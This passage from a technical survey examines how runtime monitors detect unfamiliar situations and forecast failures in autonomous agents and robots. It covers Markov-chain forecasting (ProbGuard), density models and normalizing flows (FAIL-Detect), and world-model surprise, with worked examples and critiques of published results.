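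Without smoothing, a single unseen step would make the cross-entropy infinite, so the monitor can keep smoothing and check the raw count separately. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) uses a similar two-part rule for agents that defend computer networks. A neural network lists the states that could follow the previous state and action, and the monitor flags the new state if it is not on the list or if its transition probability is below a threshold.

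When Cho and colleagues replayed traces from one dataset through an automaton built from another, at most 51% of the steps fitted, and the monitor perfectly separated these traces from those in the automaton's own dataset. This test is easy because a web-browsing agent and a coding agent share almost no activity names. In a harder test, they replaced 10% of the activities with random ones from the same dataset, and the AUROC was still at least 0.917. But a working agent doesn't act at random. In a new situation, it may well call the usual tools in the usual order with different arguments, and an automaton built from tool names would not detect the change.

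### ProbGuard: forecasting a violation

ProbGuard, which Wang and colleagues first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, uses the counts for a forecast. Domain experts write the predicates, and they also decide by hand which states are unsafe. For each pair of states, the experts' rules say whether a transition is possible at all (a car that has collided cannot go on to reach its destination, for example). The transition probabilities are

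$$\hat{P}(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + k_i\,\alpha}$$

for possible transitions and zero for the rest. Here $n_{ij}$ counts the transitions from state $s_i$ to state $s_j$, $n_i$ counts all departures from $s_i$, $k_i$ is the number of possible transitions out of it, and $\alpha$ is 1. States and probabilities together form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

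A program called a model checker then calculates, for each state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe one. Suppose that an agent in the kitchen with the stove on leaves with probability 0.2 and otherwise turns the stove off. Suppose also that an agent who has left comes back in time with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks the ten-minute rule. If $x_K$ and $x_A$ are the probabilities of an eventual violation from "kitchen" and "away", then

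$$x_K = 0.2\,x_A, \qquad x_A = 0.9\,x_K + 0.1$$

which gives $x_A \approx 0.12$ and $x_K \approx 0.02$. ProbGuard raises an alarm when the probability of *remaining safe* falls below a threshold $\theta$. With $\theta = 0.9$, it does so as soon as the agent walks out, because $1 - 0.12 = 0.88$. The violation may be ten minutes away and the state is thoroughly familiar, so no test for novelty could give this warning.

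The example works because one in ten recorded absences ended in a violation. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of their training traces contained violations, but the driving traces must have included some collisions. They built the driving chains from raw frequencies without smoothing, so a chain could give a collision a nonzero probability only if some trace ended in one. One chain gave a slow car a collision risk of 47.15%, or 56.78% with a vehicle ahead that had priority. The driving scenarios also came from a tool for generating traffic violations. In the household tests, the unmonitored agent broke safety rules in about 41% of runs, so its training traces very probably contained violations too.

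If the traces contained no collisions, raw frequencies would give a forecast risk of zero in every state, and the monitor would never raise an alarm. With smoothing, the risk would come from the smoothing formula. Suppose a car spends 10,000 recorded steps in the state "driving normally". It stays there 9,998 times, arrives at its destination twice and never collides. Adding one to each count gives 9,999, 3 and 1. The car must eventually leave the state, and it is then three times as likely to arrive as to collide, so the chain forecasts a 25% risk of collision.

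Wang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with simulated cars, which stayed in the same state in more than 99.9% of steps. With smoothing, a small error in a transition probability could grow by a factor of 10 million to 100 million in the forecast. They therefore modeled driving without smoothing, which meant treating every unrecorded transition as impossible.

They also calculated how many traces are needed for a forecast to be within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. The driving models need between 185 and 1,016 traces, and the household models between 530 and about 100,000. The experiments used 30 per scenario or task, and they say they were testing whether the models are useful with little data, not certifying them. But the two collision risks above, reported to a hundredth of a percent, differ by less than the ten-point tolerance.

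#### Lead times and false alarms in driving

The driving tests used a simulation of Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control code. For traffic rules with a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light, Wang and colleagues added a countdown to the state, so that running out of time leads to a state labeled unsafe. The table gives the average time in seconds between the alarm and the violation. A higher $\theta$ makes the monitor stricter.

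| Scenario and rule | $\theta = 0.3$ | $\theta = 0.5$ | $\theta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2. Stop for a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| 3. No collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| 4. Stop for a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| 5. Stop for a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| 6. No collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| 7. Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
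| **Safe runs flagged** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes at a threshold where the monitor also flagged every safe run, so the alarm can't distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. Without false alarms, lead times range from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. Four of the seven scenarios have more than six seconds of warning, which is enough for a car to brake, and the other three have less than one second. The monitor takes about 0.1 seconds for each calculation, so a lead of 0.01 seconds is too short to be useful.

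Even the good results are uncertain, because Wang and colleagues don't compare safe and unsafe runs of the same scenario. They measured false alarms on a separate collection of safe runs from six scenarios, such as pedestrian crossings and lane changes, and they don't say how many runs it contained. The monitor may therefore have detected dangerous scenarios without distinguishing the runs that would go wrong, like the monitor with a good AUROC that only separates hard tasks from easy ones. The yellow-light result looks a little like this, because the alarm came almost sixteen seconds before the violation. The rule allows ten seconds to stop, so the alarm must have sounded before the countdown began.

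The ProbGuard paper compares ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule. REDriver gave less advance warning in most scenarios, although its strictest setting matched ProbGuard in the yellow-light and traffic-jam scenarios. Without REDriver's false-alarm rates, we can't say which monitor is better.

#### Stopping or warning a household agent

In the household tests, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) controlled a simulated robot. Wang and colleagues measured what happened when an alarm either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt. They report no lead times for these tests. The last two columns, calculated from the others, compare each setting with the unmonitored agent.

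| Response to an alarm | $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Unsafe runs prevented | Completed runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

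Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, so the completed runs were presumably safe and stopping one is a false alarm. The strictest setting prevents 94% of unsafe runs but also stops 82% of completed ones. An ROC curve through the four "stop" settings gives an AUROC of roughly 0.63, slightly better than chance.

Warning the agent works far better than stopping it at the same threshold. The warning includes the safety rule, the current state and the risky transition, so the agent can, for example, turn off the stove before leaving. A false alarm does little harm because the agent can read the warning and carry on. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the agent's ability to correct itself rather than from the accuracy of the forecast.

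All of these results depend on the hand-written predicates. Cho and colleagues rebuilt ProbGuard with tool names as states and picked the "unsafe" ones by how often they occurred in failed runs. Even with the best of twenty configurations for each of five datasets, this version predicted task failure only weakly (AUROC 0.53 to 0.72). ProbGuard's forecasts also cover only states that occurred in the traces, and it has no stated rule for any others, so it needs a separate novelty test.

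### Coarse states and fine states

Coarse states can hide the changes a monitor is meant to detect. With the three stove predicates, an agent that has been away for one minute is in the same state as one that has been away for nine, so the forecast is the same even though the danger has grown. The state also doesn't change at six minutes, when the absence becomes longer than any recorded one, so the monitor misses the entry into an unseen region. Dividing the time away into three-minute bins would have let the monitor detect it.

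A change of language model can also go unnoticed. Cho and colleagues built automata from one model's customer-service traces and replayed other models' traces through them. On average, between 96% and 99% of the steps fit the automata. This helps an operator who wants one monitor for several models. But if a company switches to a model that behaves worse while making the same tool calls, very few steps will look unfamiliar.

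Fine states have the opposite problem. An older algorithm called k-Tails merges two states only if the same sequences of $k$ activities can follow them, so a larger $k$ gives finer states. The table compares k-Tails with merging by last activity, using traces from a simulated airline help desk.

| Method | States | Steps replayed in held-out runs |
|---|---|---|
| last activity | 18 | 100% |
| k-Tails, $k = 1$ | 38 | 97.3% |
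| k-Tails, $k = 2$ | 732 | 77.3% |

With 732 states, nearly a quarter of the steps in ordinary new runs don't fit the model, even though those steps are neither dangerous nor strange. The traces are spread over so many states that most have few visits, and many of the transitions out of them are missing from the model.

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for agents that learn by trial and error. Finer states allow a more accurate description of the best behavior, but the agent has more of them to learn, and how well it predicts depends on whether it met the relevant states in training. Zolfagharian and colleagues predicted safety violations in three simple control tasks and found that a middle range was most accurate. Accuracy fell when the states were too coarse to separate safe runs from unsafe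 ones, and also when there were too many states to learn from.

Labeled violations made it possible to find that range. An engineer with only traces can replay held-out familiar runs and count the false alarms, which shows when the states are too fine. Those runs can't show when the states are too coarse, because they don't contain the unfamiliar situations that coarse states would hide. Tuning on familiar runs alone therefore favors coarse states, and the monitor with the fewest false alarms may also detect the fewest unfamiliar situations.

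Coarse states also make it less safe to assume that the next step depends only on the current state. In SWE-agent's traces, knowing the last activity reduces the uncertainty about the next one from 2.16 bits to 1.06. Knowing the last two reduces it to 0.80, and a third adds almost nothing. A model that remembers only the last activity therefore captures most of the regularity, but not all of it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes testing the assumption before relying on a forecast. Its tool, TraceToChain, fits a Markov chain to agent traces, checks statistically whether the chain matches them, and puts uncertainty intervals around the results. It would be sensible to add such a test to ProbGuard, though it can only check the fit to recorded behavior.

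### What to do in a state with no record

Sooner or later a run will reach a state with a count of zero, and the monitor needs a rule for it. Zolfagharian and colleagues faced this choice in 2023 with SMARLA, a monitor for agents trained by reinforcement learning. SMARLA reads the agent's *Q-values*, the rewards that the agent expects from each action, so it needs more than an ordinary trace. It gives each Q-value a bin number,

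$$b(s,a) = \left\lceil Q(s,a)/d \right\rceil$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, $d$ is the width of a bin, and the brackets mean rounding up. Two situations belong to the same state if their bin numbers agree for every action. With $d = 0.2$, expected rewards of 0.45 and 0.55 fall into the same bin and 0.65 falls into the next. In a highway-driving task, this reduced 115,730 different situations to 136 states. A classifier trained on labeled safe and unsafe runs then estimated the risk from the set of states that the agent had visited so far.

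SMARLA was tested on 1,000 new runs of each task. In the pole-balancing task, it predicted all 99 violations, an average of 104 steps ahead, with false alarms on 1% of safe runs. In the highway task, it predicted 40 of 59 collisions, about three steps ahead on average, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%.

Zolfagharian and colleagues considered two rules for unseen states. The monitor could stop the run, which is cautious but disruptive, or ignore the state and keep estimating risk from the familiar ones. They chose the second rule because unseen states were few and the predictions remained accurate. That was reasonable for their test, where the new runs came from the same agent and simulator as the training runs. After a change in the environment, however, unseen states could become common, and the monitor would base its estimate on an ever smaller part of the run. It could then report a low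 risk simply because few of the states were familiar. It might be better to keep the risk estimate as it is and raise a separate alarm for unseen states.

Newer work tries to learn the states automatically, which may determine whether a monitor ever reports an unseen state. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort an agent's actions and the resulting observations into categories. The language model proposes categories from all the runs, merges those with similar meanings, and then assigns one pair of categories to every step. The Alergia algorithm builds a Markov chain from the labeled steps by merging states whose continuations look statistically alike. Two states with the same label can stay separate if their continuations differ, so the chain can retain some memory of how the agent reached them. *ATLAS* also cites TriCEGAR, which uses decision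 trees to learn predicates from execution logs.

The ATLAS experiments used an agent that tries to break into twelve deliberately vulnerable computers, with 20 runs on each. For one computer, the chain had 57 states. Each run could last at most 20 turns, so there were at most 400 recorded steps, or about seven per state, and many ordinary transitions are probably missing. Monitoring with ATLAS is still only planned, but one experiment followed a chain during live runs. A small language model classified each step, and the chain was used to suggest the next one. This raised the small model's successes from 1 in 60 attempts to 23 in 60, so following an agent through learned states in real time is feasible.

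In that experiment, the classifier had to assign every step to an existing category. This is fine for giving advice but a serious weakness for detecting novelty. If an agent does something unprecedented and the classifier gives it the nearest familiar label, the count is not zero and the monitor raises no alarm. A monitor built this way would need a category for steps that fit nowhere else, and a classifier that actually assigns steps to it.

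## How does a density model flag an unfamiliar situation?

A density model scores each situation by how densely the recorded traces cover similar ones, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score is too low. The engineer doesn't need to list states or categories, or decide beforehand which situations count as the same, but does have to decide what to score and in which units.

### One observation, a window or a whole trace

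Suppose the household agent walks to the porch, forgets the package, walks back, and does this twenty times. Every camera image is familiar, so a density over single observations stays high. A window long enough to contain several trips would get a low density, because no recorded window resembles it. A density over whole traces would also be low, but only after much of the run has passed.

Long windows need more data. A window of ten observations contains ten times as many numbers as a single observation, so the same traces cover the possible windows far more thinly, and ordinary runs start to look unusual. The engineer can instead score single observations and average the scores over a window. Averaging prevents false alarms from one odd observation, but it can hide a brief danger, and it ignores the order of events.

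The likelihood of a whole trace is a product of one factor per step, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(o_1, \ldots, o_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(o_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1})$$

The sum depends on the length of the run, and for continuous measurements, whether a longer run raises or lowers it depends on the units. Suppose each step adds one independent duration, spread evenly between zero and six minutes. Its density is 1/6 per minute, 1/360 per second or 10 per hour.

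| Unit | Log density of one step | Fifty steps | One hundred steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| seconds | −5.89 | −294 | −589 |
| minutes | −1.79 | −90 | −179 |
| hours | +2.30 | +115 | +230 |

The longer run looks less likely when time is measured in seconds or minutes and more likely when it is measured in hours, although both runs are ordinary. A monitor can avoid this by dividing each run's score by its number of steps, or by comparing a run only with familiar runs at the same step.

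Many robot monitors do neither. In the tests in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, every detector except those built on vision-language models summed its scores from the start of the run and compared the total with a threshold. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FIPER, compared such running totals with totals over the last few steps. Running totals could raise accuracy, but the alarms came much later, and the accuracy gain was largest where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones. The totals were mostly detecting how long a run had lasted, like the step counter that beat FIPER on PushT.

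### Normalizing flows

An engineer can estimate a density from a histogram when there are only one or two measurements, but this soon becomes impractical as measurements are added. A monitor for a robot arm may receive 274 numbers at each step, and even two bins per number would give $2^{274}$ cells, nearly all of them empty.

A *normalizing flow* is an invertible function $f$, usually a neural network, that turns complicated data into simple noise. The noise normally follows a standard Gaussian distribution, whose density $p_Z$ is easy to calculate. The density of the data then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

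$$p_X(x) = p_Z(f(x)) \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x) \right|$$

The second factor measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. If $f$ stretches a small interval to twice its length, the same probability covers twice the length, so the density before stretching was twice as high as after. Training adjusts $f$ to maximize the average log density of the recorded data.

Suppose the agent's trips out of the kitchen have a median length of two minutes, and $f(x) = 2\ln(x/2)$ turns a trip's length $x$ into standard Gaussian noise. The stretching factor is $2/x$.

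| Trip | Noise value $f(x)$ | Density of the noise | Stretching | Density per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | −1.39 | 0.153 | 2 | 0.305 |
| 2 minutes | 0 | 0.399 | 1 | 0.399 |
| 4 minutes | 1.39 | 0.153 | 0.5 | 0.076 |

Simpler methods skip the density and only rank situations by how unusual they are:

- *Nearest-neighbor distance* is the distance from a new observation to the closest recorded one. Garov and Chaudhuri's rule of accepting everything within $\tau$ of a recorded example uses this score.
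- *Clustering* replaces the recorded observations with a few centers and measures the distance to the closest. PCA-kmeans, a common baseline in robotics, first compresses the observations and then uses 64 centers.
- *Random network distillation* (RND) uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, so its output is arbitrary but fixed. The other learns to reproduce that output on familiar observations, and the score is the gap between them. On unfamiliar observations the second network has had no practice, so the gap is usually larger.

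### FAIL-Detect

The most thorough test of a flow as a failure monitor comes from the Toyota Research Institute. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. Its monitor, FAIL-Detect, learns a score from successful demonstrations only. It then uses conformal calibration on further successful runs to set a separate threshold for each step, chosen so that it should flag at most 5% of successes. The score uses only the last two observations (robot positions and image features). The image features come from an encoder trained together with the robot's control network, so FAIL-Detect needs slightly more than traces.

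Xu and colleagues tried two scores based on a flow. The first, logpO, is the log density of the observation. It requires the stretching factor along the whole path from data to noise, which is hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions. The second, logpZO, omits the stretching factor and measures only how unusual the corresponding noise is. In the kitchen example, a one-minute trip is four times as likely as a four-minute trip under logpO, while logpZO gives both the same score, $1.39^2 \approx 1.92$.

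To compute logpZO, they train a network $f_\theta$ on mixtures of an observation $O$ and random noise $Z$, with $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$f_\theta\big(O + s(Z - O),\, s\big) \approx Z - O$$

For a new observation, the estimated noise is $Z_O = O + f_\theta(O, 0)$, and the score is its squared length $\|Z_O\|^2$. Xu and colleagues expect $Z_O$ to look like Gaussian noise when the observation is familiar. I think this is slightly wrong. At $s = 0$ the network receives only $O$. If training pairs each observation with independent noise, the best prediction of $Z - O$ is $-O$, because the noise averages to zero. A perfectly trained network would therefore give $Z_O = 0$ for every familiar observation. The score then measures the network's error on a task it was trained to do only on familiar data, which makes it closer to RND than to a density.

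#### Tasks and results

The four simulated tasks were placing a square nut on a peg (Square), passing a hammer between two arms (Transport), moving a can (Can) and assembling a frame (Toolhang). Xu and colleagues created unfamiliar conditions by raising the camera 10 cm during the run. On a real two-armed robot, the tasks were folding a red towel and wiping up a spill. The unfamiliar conditions for the robot were a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, and a green cleaning towel where the demonstrations had only white and gray ones. In another test, a person pulled the red towel away after the first fold.

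The two baselines were PCA-kmeans and STAC. STAC samples 256 possible plans from the robot's control network at each step and checks whether they agree with the plans from the previous step, so it needs access to the network. It took 1.45 seconds per step, while logpZO took about 0.04 seconds.

In simulation, logpZO was the most accurate score in 10 of 16 comparisons (eight settings, each with two measures of accuracy), and RND was in 4. On the real robot, logpZO was the most accurate in 5 of 12. With the best score picked for each case, balanced accuracy and its weighted variant averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. An operator has to choose one score beforehand, and so should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

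For individual tasks, Xu and colleagues plot the logpZO results as bars and print numbers only for RND and STAC. The table shows those numbers for the unmodified simulations, with times in steps.

| Task | Share of runs that succeeded | Weighted accuracy, RND | Weighted accuracy, STAC | Average successful run | Average STAC alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 151 | 352 |
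| Transport | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 469 | 655 |
| Toolhang | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 480 | 662 |
| Can | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 116 | 384 |

Weighted accuracy is $\beta \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\beta) \cdot \text{TNR}$, where TPR is the share of failures flagged, TNR is the share of successes not flagged, and $\beta$ is the share of runs that succeeded. A monitor that flags every run therefore scores $\beta$, which is higher than RND's score on all four tasks. Balanced accuracy is fairer because the same useless monitor scores only 0.50.

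Xu and colleagues measure detection time from the start of the run, so their results don't establish whether an alarm came before or after a failure, or by how much. By this measure, logpZO was among the three fastest scores in seven of eight simulated settings, and STAC usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have finished. In the runs they illustrate, logpZO crosses the threshold when the nut slips from the gripper, when both arms drop the hammer, or when a fold fails, so these alarms detect failures that are already happening.

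The tests on the real robot also showed that a run can enter an unfamiliar region and still succeed. With thresholds set from familiar conditions, some scores flagged every run that began with an unfamiliar towel, including the successful ones. Thresholds set from successful runs under the new conditions worked better, but once those runs have been collected, the region is no longer unseen.

#### Two later tests

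Römer and colleagues rebuilt logpZO and tested it on five other tasks, where its balanced accuracy averaged 0.69. In failed runs that it flagged, the alarm came on average 35% of the maximum run length after the start. The appendix to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* separates missed failures from false alarms. Each cell below gives the share of failures flagged, then the share of successes not flagged.

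| Task | logpZO | PCA-kmeans | RND on learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 57%, 77% | 93%, 20% | 92%, 26% |
| Stacking blocks | 48%, 90% | 100%, 51% | 98%, 42% |
| PushT | 17%, 93% | 100%, 17% | 80%, 31% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 54%, 76% | 100%, 30% | 77%, 67% |
| Pushing a chair | 100%, 83% | 100%, 0% | 98%, 61% |

The logpZO monitor caught every failure with the chair but only about one in six on PushT. PCA-kmeans caught nearly every failure because it flagged most successful runs too. These results used the best window and threshold type for each method. When Römer and colleagues applied logpZO to single steps with a more sensitive threshold, it also flagged most successful runs.

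Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) found an even worse false alarm problem in *PREFAIL*. They had a robot arm carry a loose object on a tray at maximum speed. For each failed run, they replayed the motion with emergency stops at different moments to find the last moment at which stopping would have saved the object. This is a much better reference point than the start of the run, because it shows whether an alarm came early enough to be useful. They then ran FAIL-Detect with five scores and two kinds of control network, and all ten versions flagged every test run. With logpZO in simulation, only 38.9% of alarms were correct. The alarms came about a tenth of the way to the last useful moment, but they could not distinguish failures from successes because every run triggered one. A threshold calibrated as Xu and colleagues propose should flag only about 5% of successful runs that are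 like the calibration runs, so the cause may have been a mismatch between calibration and test runs rather than the scores.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar data

In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues found a more basic problem with densities. They trained generative models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models then gave *higher* likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of picture they had learned from. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that the problem affects several types of model, including flows.

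Part of the explanation is that the most likely point need not resemble any real example. In a standard Gaussian with 274 dimensions, the density is highest at the center, but practically no sample falls near it, because a random sample's squared distance from the center is typically about 274, give or take 23. The density at the center is about $e^{137}$ times the density at a typical sample. As *Machine Learning* (2025) explains, unfamiliar data can therefore score higher than training data by lying closer to the peak.

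Flows also tend to learn the wrong features of images. *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024) cites Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that flows encode visual appearance directly and learn nothing about the content. Suppose steam covers the kitchen camera and leaves a smooth gray image. The agent can no longer see the stove, but a flow might well rate this image as more normal than a clear view of the kitchen. The coding agent stuck in a loop could be rated as normal for a similar reason.

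### Why a perfect density is not enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density would remain an unreliable test for anomalies even if a better model fixed these errors and got the density exactly right. The same event can be recorded in different ways without losing information. Its density depends on which way is chosen, because of the stretching factor, but whether it is an anomaly shouldn't.

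The trips out of the kitchen show this in one dimension. An engineer could record a trip's length in minutes, the logarithm of that length, or the rate in trips per minute. The engineer could also record the share of trips that are shorter, which is 0.08 for a one-minute trip and 0.92 for a four-minute trip. Each of these numbers determines the others.

| What the log contains | Density of a 1-minute trip | Density of a 4-minute trip | Which looks more unusual? |
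|---|---|---|---|
| length in minutes | 0.305 | 0.076 | 4 minutes |
| logarithm of the length | 0.305 | 0.305 | neither |
| trips per minute | 0.305 | 1.221 | 1 minute |
| share of shorter trips | 1 | 1 | neither |

Every density in the table is exact. The last row works for any continuous distribution in one dimension and gives every point the same density, so a density threshold can't separate any points from the others.

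Le Lan and Dinh prove that, by changing how data is recorded, an engineer can give its points almost any density ranking. In two or more dimensions, the engineer can even swap the densities of a familiar and an unfamiliar point without changing the overall distribution, so knowing that the distribution is Gaussian doesn't settle which points are anomalous. In their example with ordinary pixel values, a few white pixels stand out in a nearly black picture. The shades of black occupy a thousand times as much color space as the white, so their probability is spread more thinly, and black and white have equal density.

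This argument is correct, but it doesn't apply to a region that is unseen in the strictest sense. Such a region has a density of exactly zero, which stays zero in every recording, whatever the units. Le Lan and Dinh assume a positive density everywhere because learned models spread some probability over all possible inputs. As with zero counts, traces alone can't show that a density is exactly zero.

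Discrete states also avoid the problem, because a state's probability doesn't change when an engineer renames it. The probability does depend on where the engineer drew the boundaries between states. That choice is explicit in a state abstraction, whereas with a density it is often implicit in the format of the log.

### Do the replies work?

One reply is to flag scores that are too high as well as too low. A *typicality test* compares the average log density of $N$ observations with its expected value and raises no alarm if

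$$\left| H + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n) \right| \leq \epsilon$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over familiar data. This would catch an observation at the center of the 274-dimensional Gaussian, which an ordinary threshold would accept.

The test works badly on single observations in few dimensions. For trip lengths in minutes, $H$ is about 1.42. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, the test accepts a one-minute trip but flags a trip of a minute and a half, which is the most common length. Averaging over many observations helps, but *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) points out that the test still fails if unfamiliar data have the same distribution of likelihoods as familiar data. The results also depend on how the log expresses trip length. If it records each trip as the share of trips that are shorter, the test never raises an alarm.

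Another reply is to divide by a second density that describes what anomalies might look like. The stretching factor cancels, so the ratio is the same in every recording. But the engineer has to guess how anomalies are distributed. Guessing that they are spread evenly over all lengths gives a different ratio from guessing that they are spread evenly over all rates, so the disagreement in the table returns. *Machine Learning* likewise says that methods that assume a form for unfamiliar data succeed only if the assumption is realistic.

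The evidence is better for scoring learned features than for scoring raw images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested flows on 47 datasets of ordinary tables and 10 of image or text features. The flows rarely gave unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than familiar data, and they were competitive with 13 other methods. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from raw images to the number of dimensions and the correlations between them. This is encouraging for agent traces, since a log of durations, tool names and error counts looks more like a table than a photograph.

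It suggests that the features engineers use rarely cause trouble, though it doesn't refute Le Lan and Dinh, whose argument covers learned features too. FAIL-Detect and its later tests already used learned features, and the results ranged from very good to useless. A feature extractor also discards whatever its training didn't reward. If it learned only to locate pots and packages, smoke and steam might produce the same features, and no density over those features could separate them.

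### When can the score rise before entry?

To warn before the density drops to the level that counts as unseen, the monitor needs a second, higher level that triggers the alarm. The lead time is the time the run spends between the two levels. The monitor gives advance warning only if the run passes through situations that the traces cover sparsely.

A long trip out of the kitchen has such an approach. With the distribution above, only 5% of trips last longer than 4 minutes 33 seconds. If the alarm sounds at that point and the longest recorded trip took 5 minutes 50 seconds, the alarm comes 77 seconds before the trip enters the unseen region. Under unchanged conditions, only about a third of the trips that trigger the alarm would go on to break the record, so many of its warnings would be unnecessary.

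Suppose the kitchen has a cellar door that the agent has passed a thousand times and never opened. The hallway in front of it is one of the best-covered places in the traces, so the density stays high until the door opens. The model can raise an alarm no earlier than when the agent enters. Scoring a longer window of recent steps gives an earlier warning only if the agent's route to the door was already unusual.

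Most of the unfamiliar conditions in FAIL-Detect's tests were of this abrupt kind. The camera moved at a preset step, whatever the robot was doing, and the crumpled and green towels were there from the start. But in the pretzel task, Römer and colleagues turned the rope around its own axis, which changed how it bent without showing in the first images. The rope started to spring back only after the robot had laid down one end, so a density score had nothing unusual to detect until then.

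## What does the surprise of a world model reveal, and when?

A monitor that predicts where the rope should be can detect when it springs back. World models make this kind of prediction, but their surprise can rise only after something unexpected has happened. They can also predict the outcome of an action before the agent takes it, which gives a monitor a chance to warn before the agent enters an unseen region.

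### From prediction to surprise

Camera images contain far more detail than a monitor needs, so most world models predict a *latent state* instead, a list of numbers that summarizes the situation. Dreamer, a widely used family of world models, is *recurrent*, meaning that it carries a summary of the past from step to step. Each step has three parts:

1. The model updates the history $h_t$ from the previous history, the previous latent state and the last action.
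2. It predicts the current latent state from the history alone. The prediction is a probability distribution, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$.
3. It takes in the observation $x_t$ and corrects the prediction to $p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$.

*Bayesian surprise* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the corrected distribution from the predicted one:

$$S_t = \sum_{z} p(z \mid h_t, x_t)\,\log_2 \frac{p(z \mid h_t, x_t)}{p(z \mid h_t)}$$

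Suppose the latent state has only two values, "stove lit" and "stove out", and the history gives "lit" a probability of 99%. An ordinary camera image raises this to 99.5%, so the surprise is 0.002 bits. If a gas fault has put out the flame, the image might lower the probability of "lit" to 2%. The surprise is then $0.02 \log_2(0.02/0.99) + 0.98 \log_2(0.98/0.01)$, or about 6.4 bits.

This measure differs from the improbability of the observation itself. If steam covers the camera, the image is improbable but contains no information about the stove. A good encoder would leave the estimate at 99%, so the surprise would be zero.

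### A limit that comes from the model

Someone still has to decide how much surprise is too much. Zollicoffer and colleagues object that choosing a threshold requires some idea of the novelties to come, so they calculate a limit from the world model itself. They run the model twice more with an empty history $h_0$, once with the current observation and once without it. The alarm sounds if

$$S_t > \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_0)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)\big]$$

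The right-hand side measures how much the current image alone improves on a blank guess. An alarm means the prediction from the history missed by more than this improvement. In the stove example, suppose the blank guess is 50% for each state, and the image alone gives 95% to the state it shows.

| Quantity, in bits | Stove lit as usual | Gas fault |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.002 | 6.37 |
| Divergence from the blank guess | 0.95 | 0.86 |
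| Divergence from the image-only estimate | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Limit | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Alarm | no | yes |

The limit needs no tuning, but it doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate, whereas conformal calibration does for familiar runs. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary observation can exceed the limit, because KL divergence isn't a true distance.

They tested the method in a small grid world called MiniGrid, in four Atari games and on four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite. In each case they trained an agent and its world model in the normal environment, then changed something and recorded 300 runs. They compared the method with two others, RIQN and PP-Mare, whose thresholds they tuned for each environment. RIQN uses five recurrent networks to predict each feature of the next observation and accumulates the errors. PP-Mare draws one image from the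 predicted latent state and another from the corrected state, then compares their pixels.

The KL method's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN's averaged 31% on Atari and 28% on the simulated bodies, and reached 52% in the grid world. Zollicoffer and colleagues don't say whether these are percentages of steps or of runs. If they are percentages of steps, even a 1% rate means about one false alarm every hundred steps.

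### Visible changes and altered physics

The delays varied greatly. The table shows selected results for the KL method. AUROC here measures how well surprise separates novel from ordinary observations, not failed from successful runs.

| Environment | What changed | Average delay, in steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (Atari) | all cars became invisible | ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99 |
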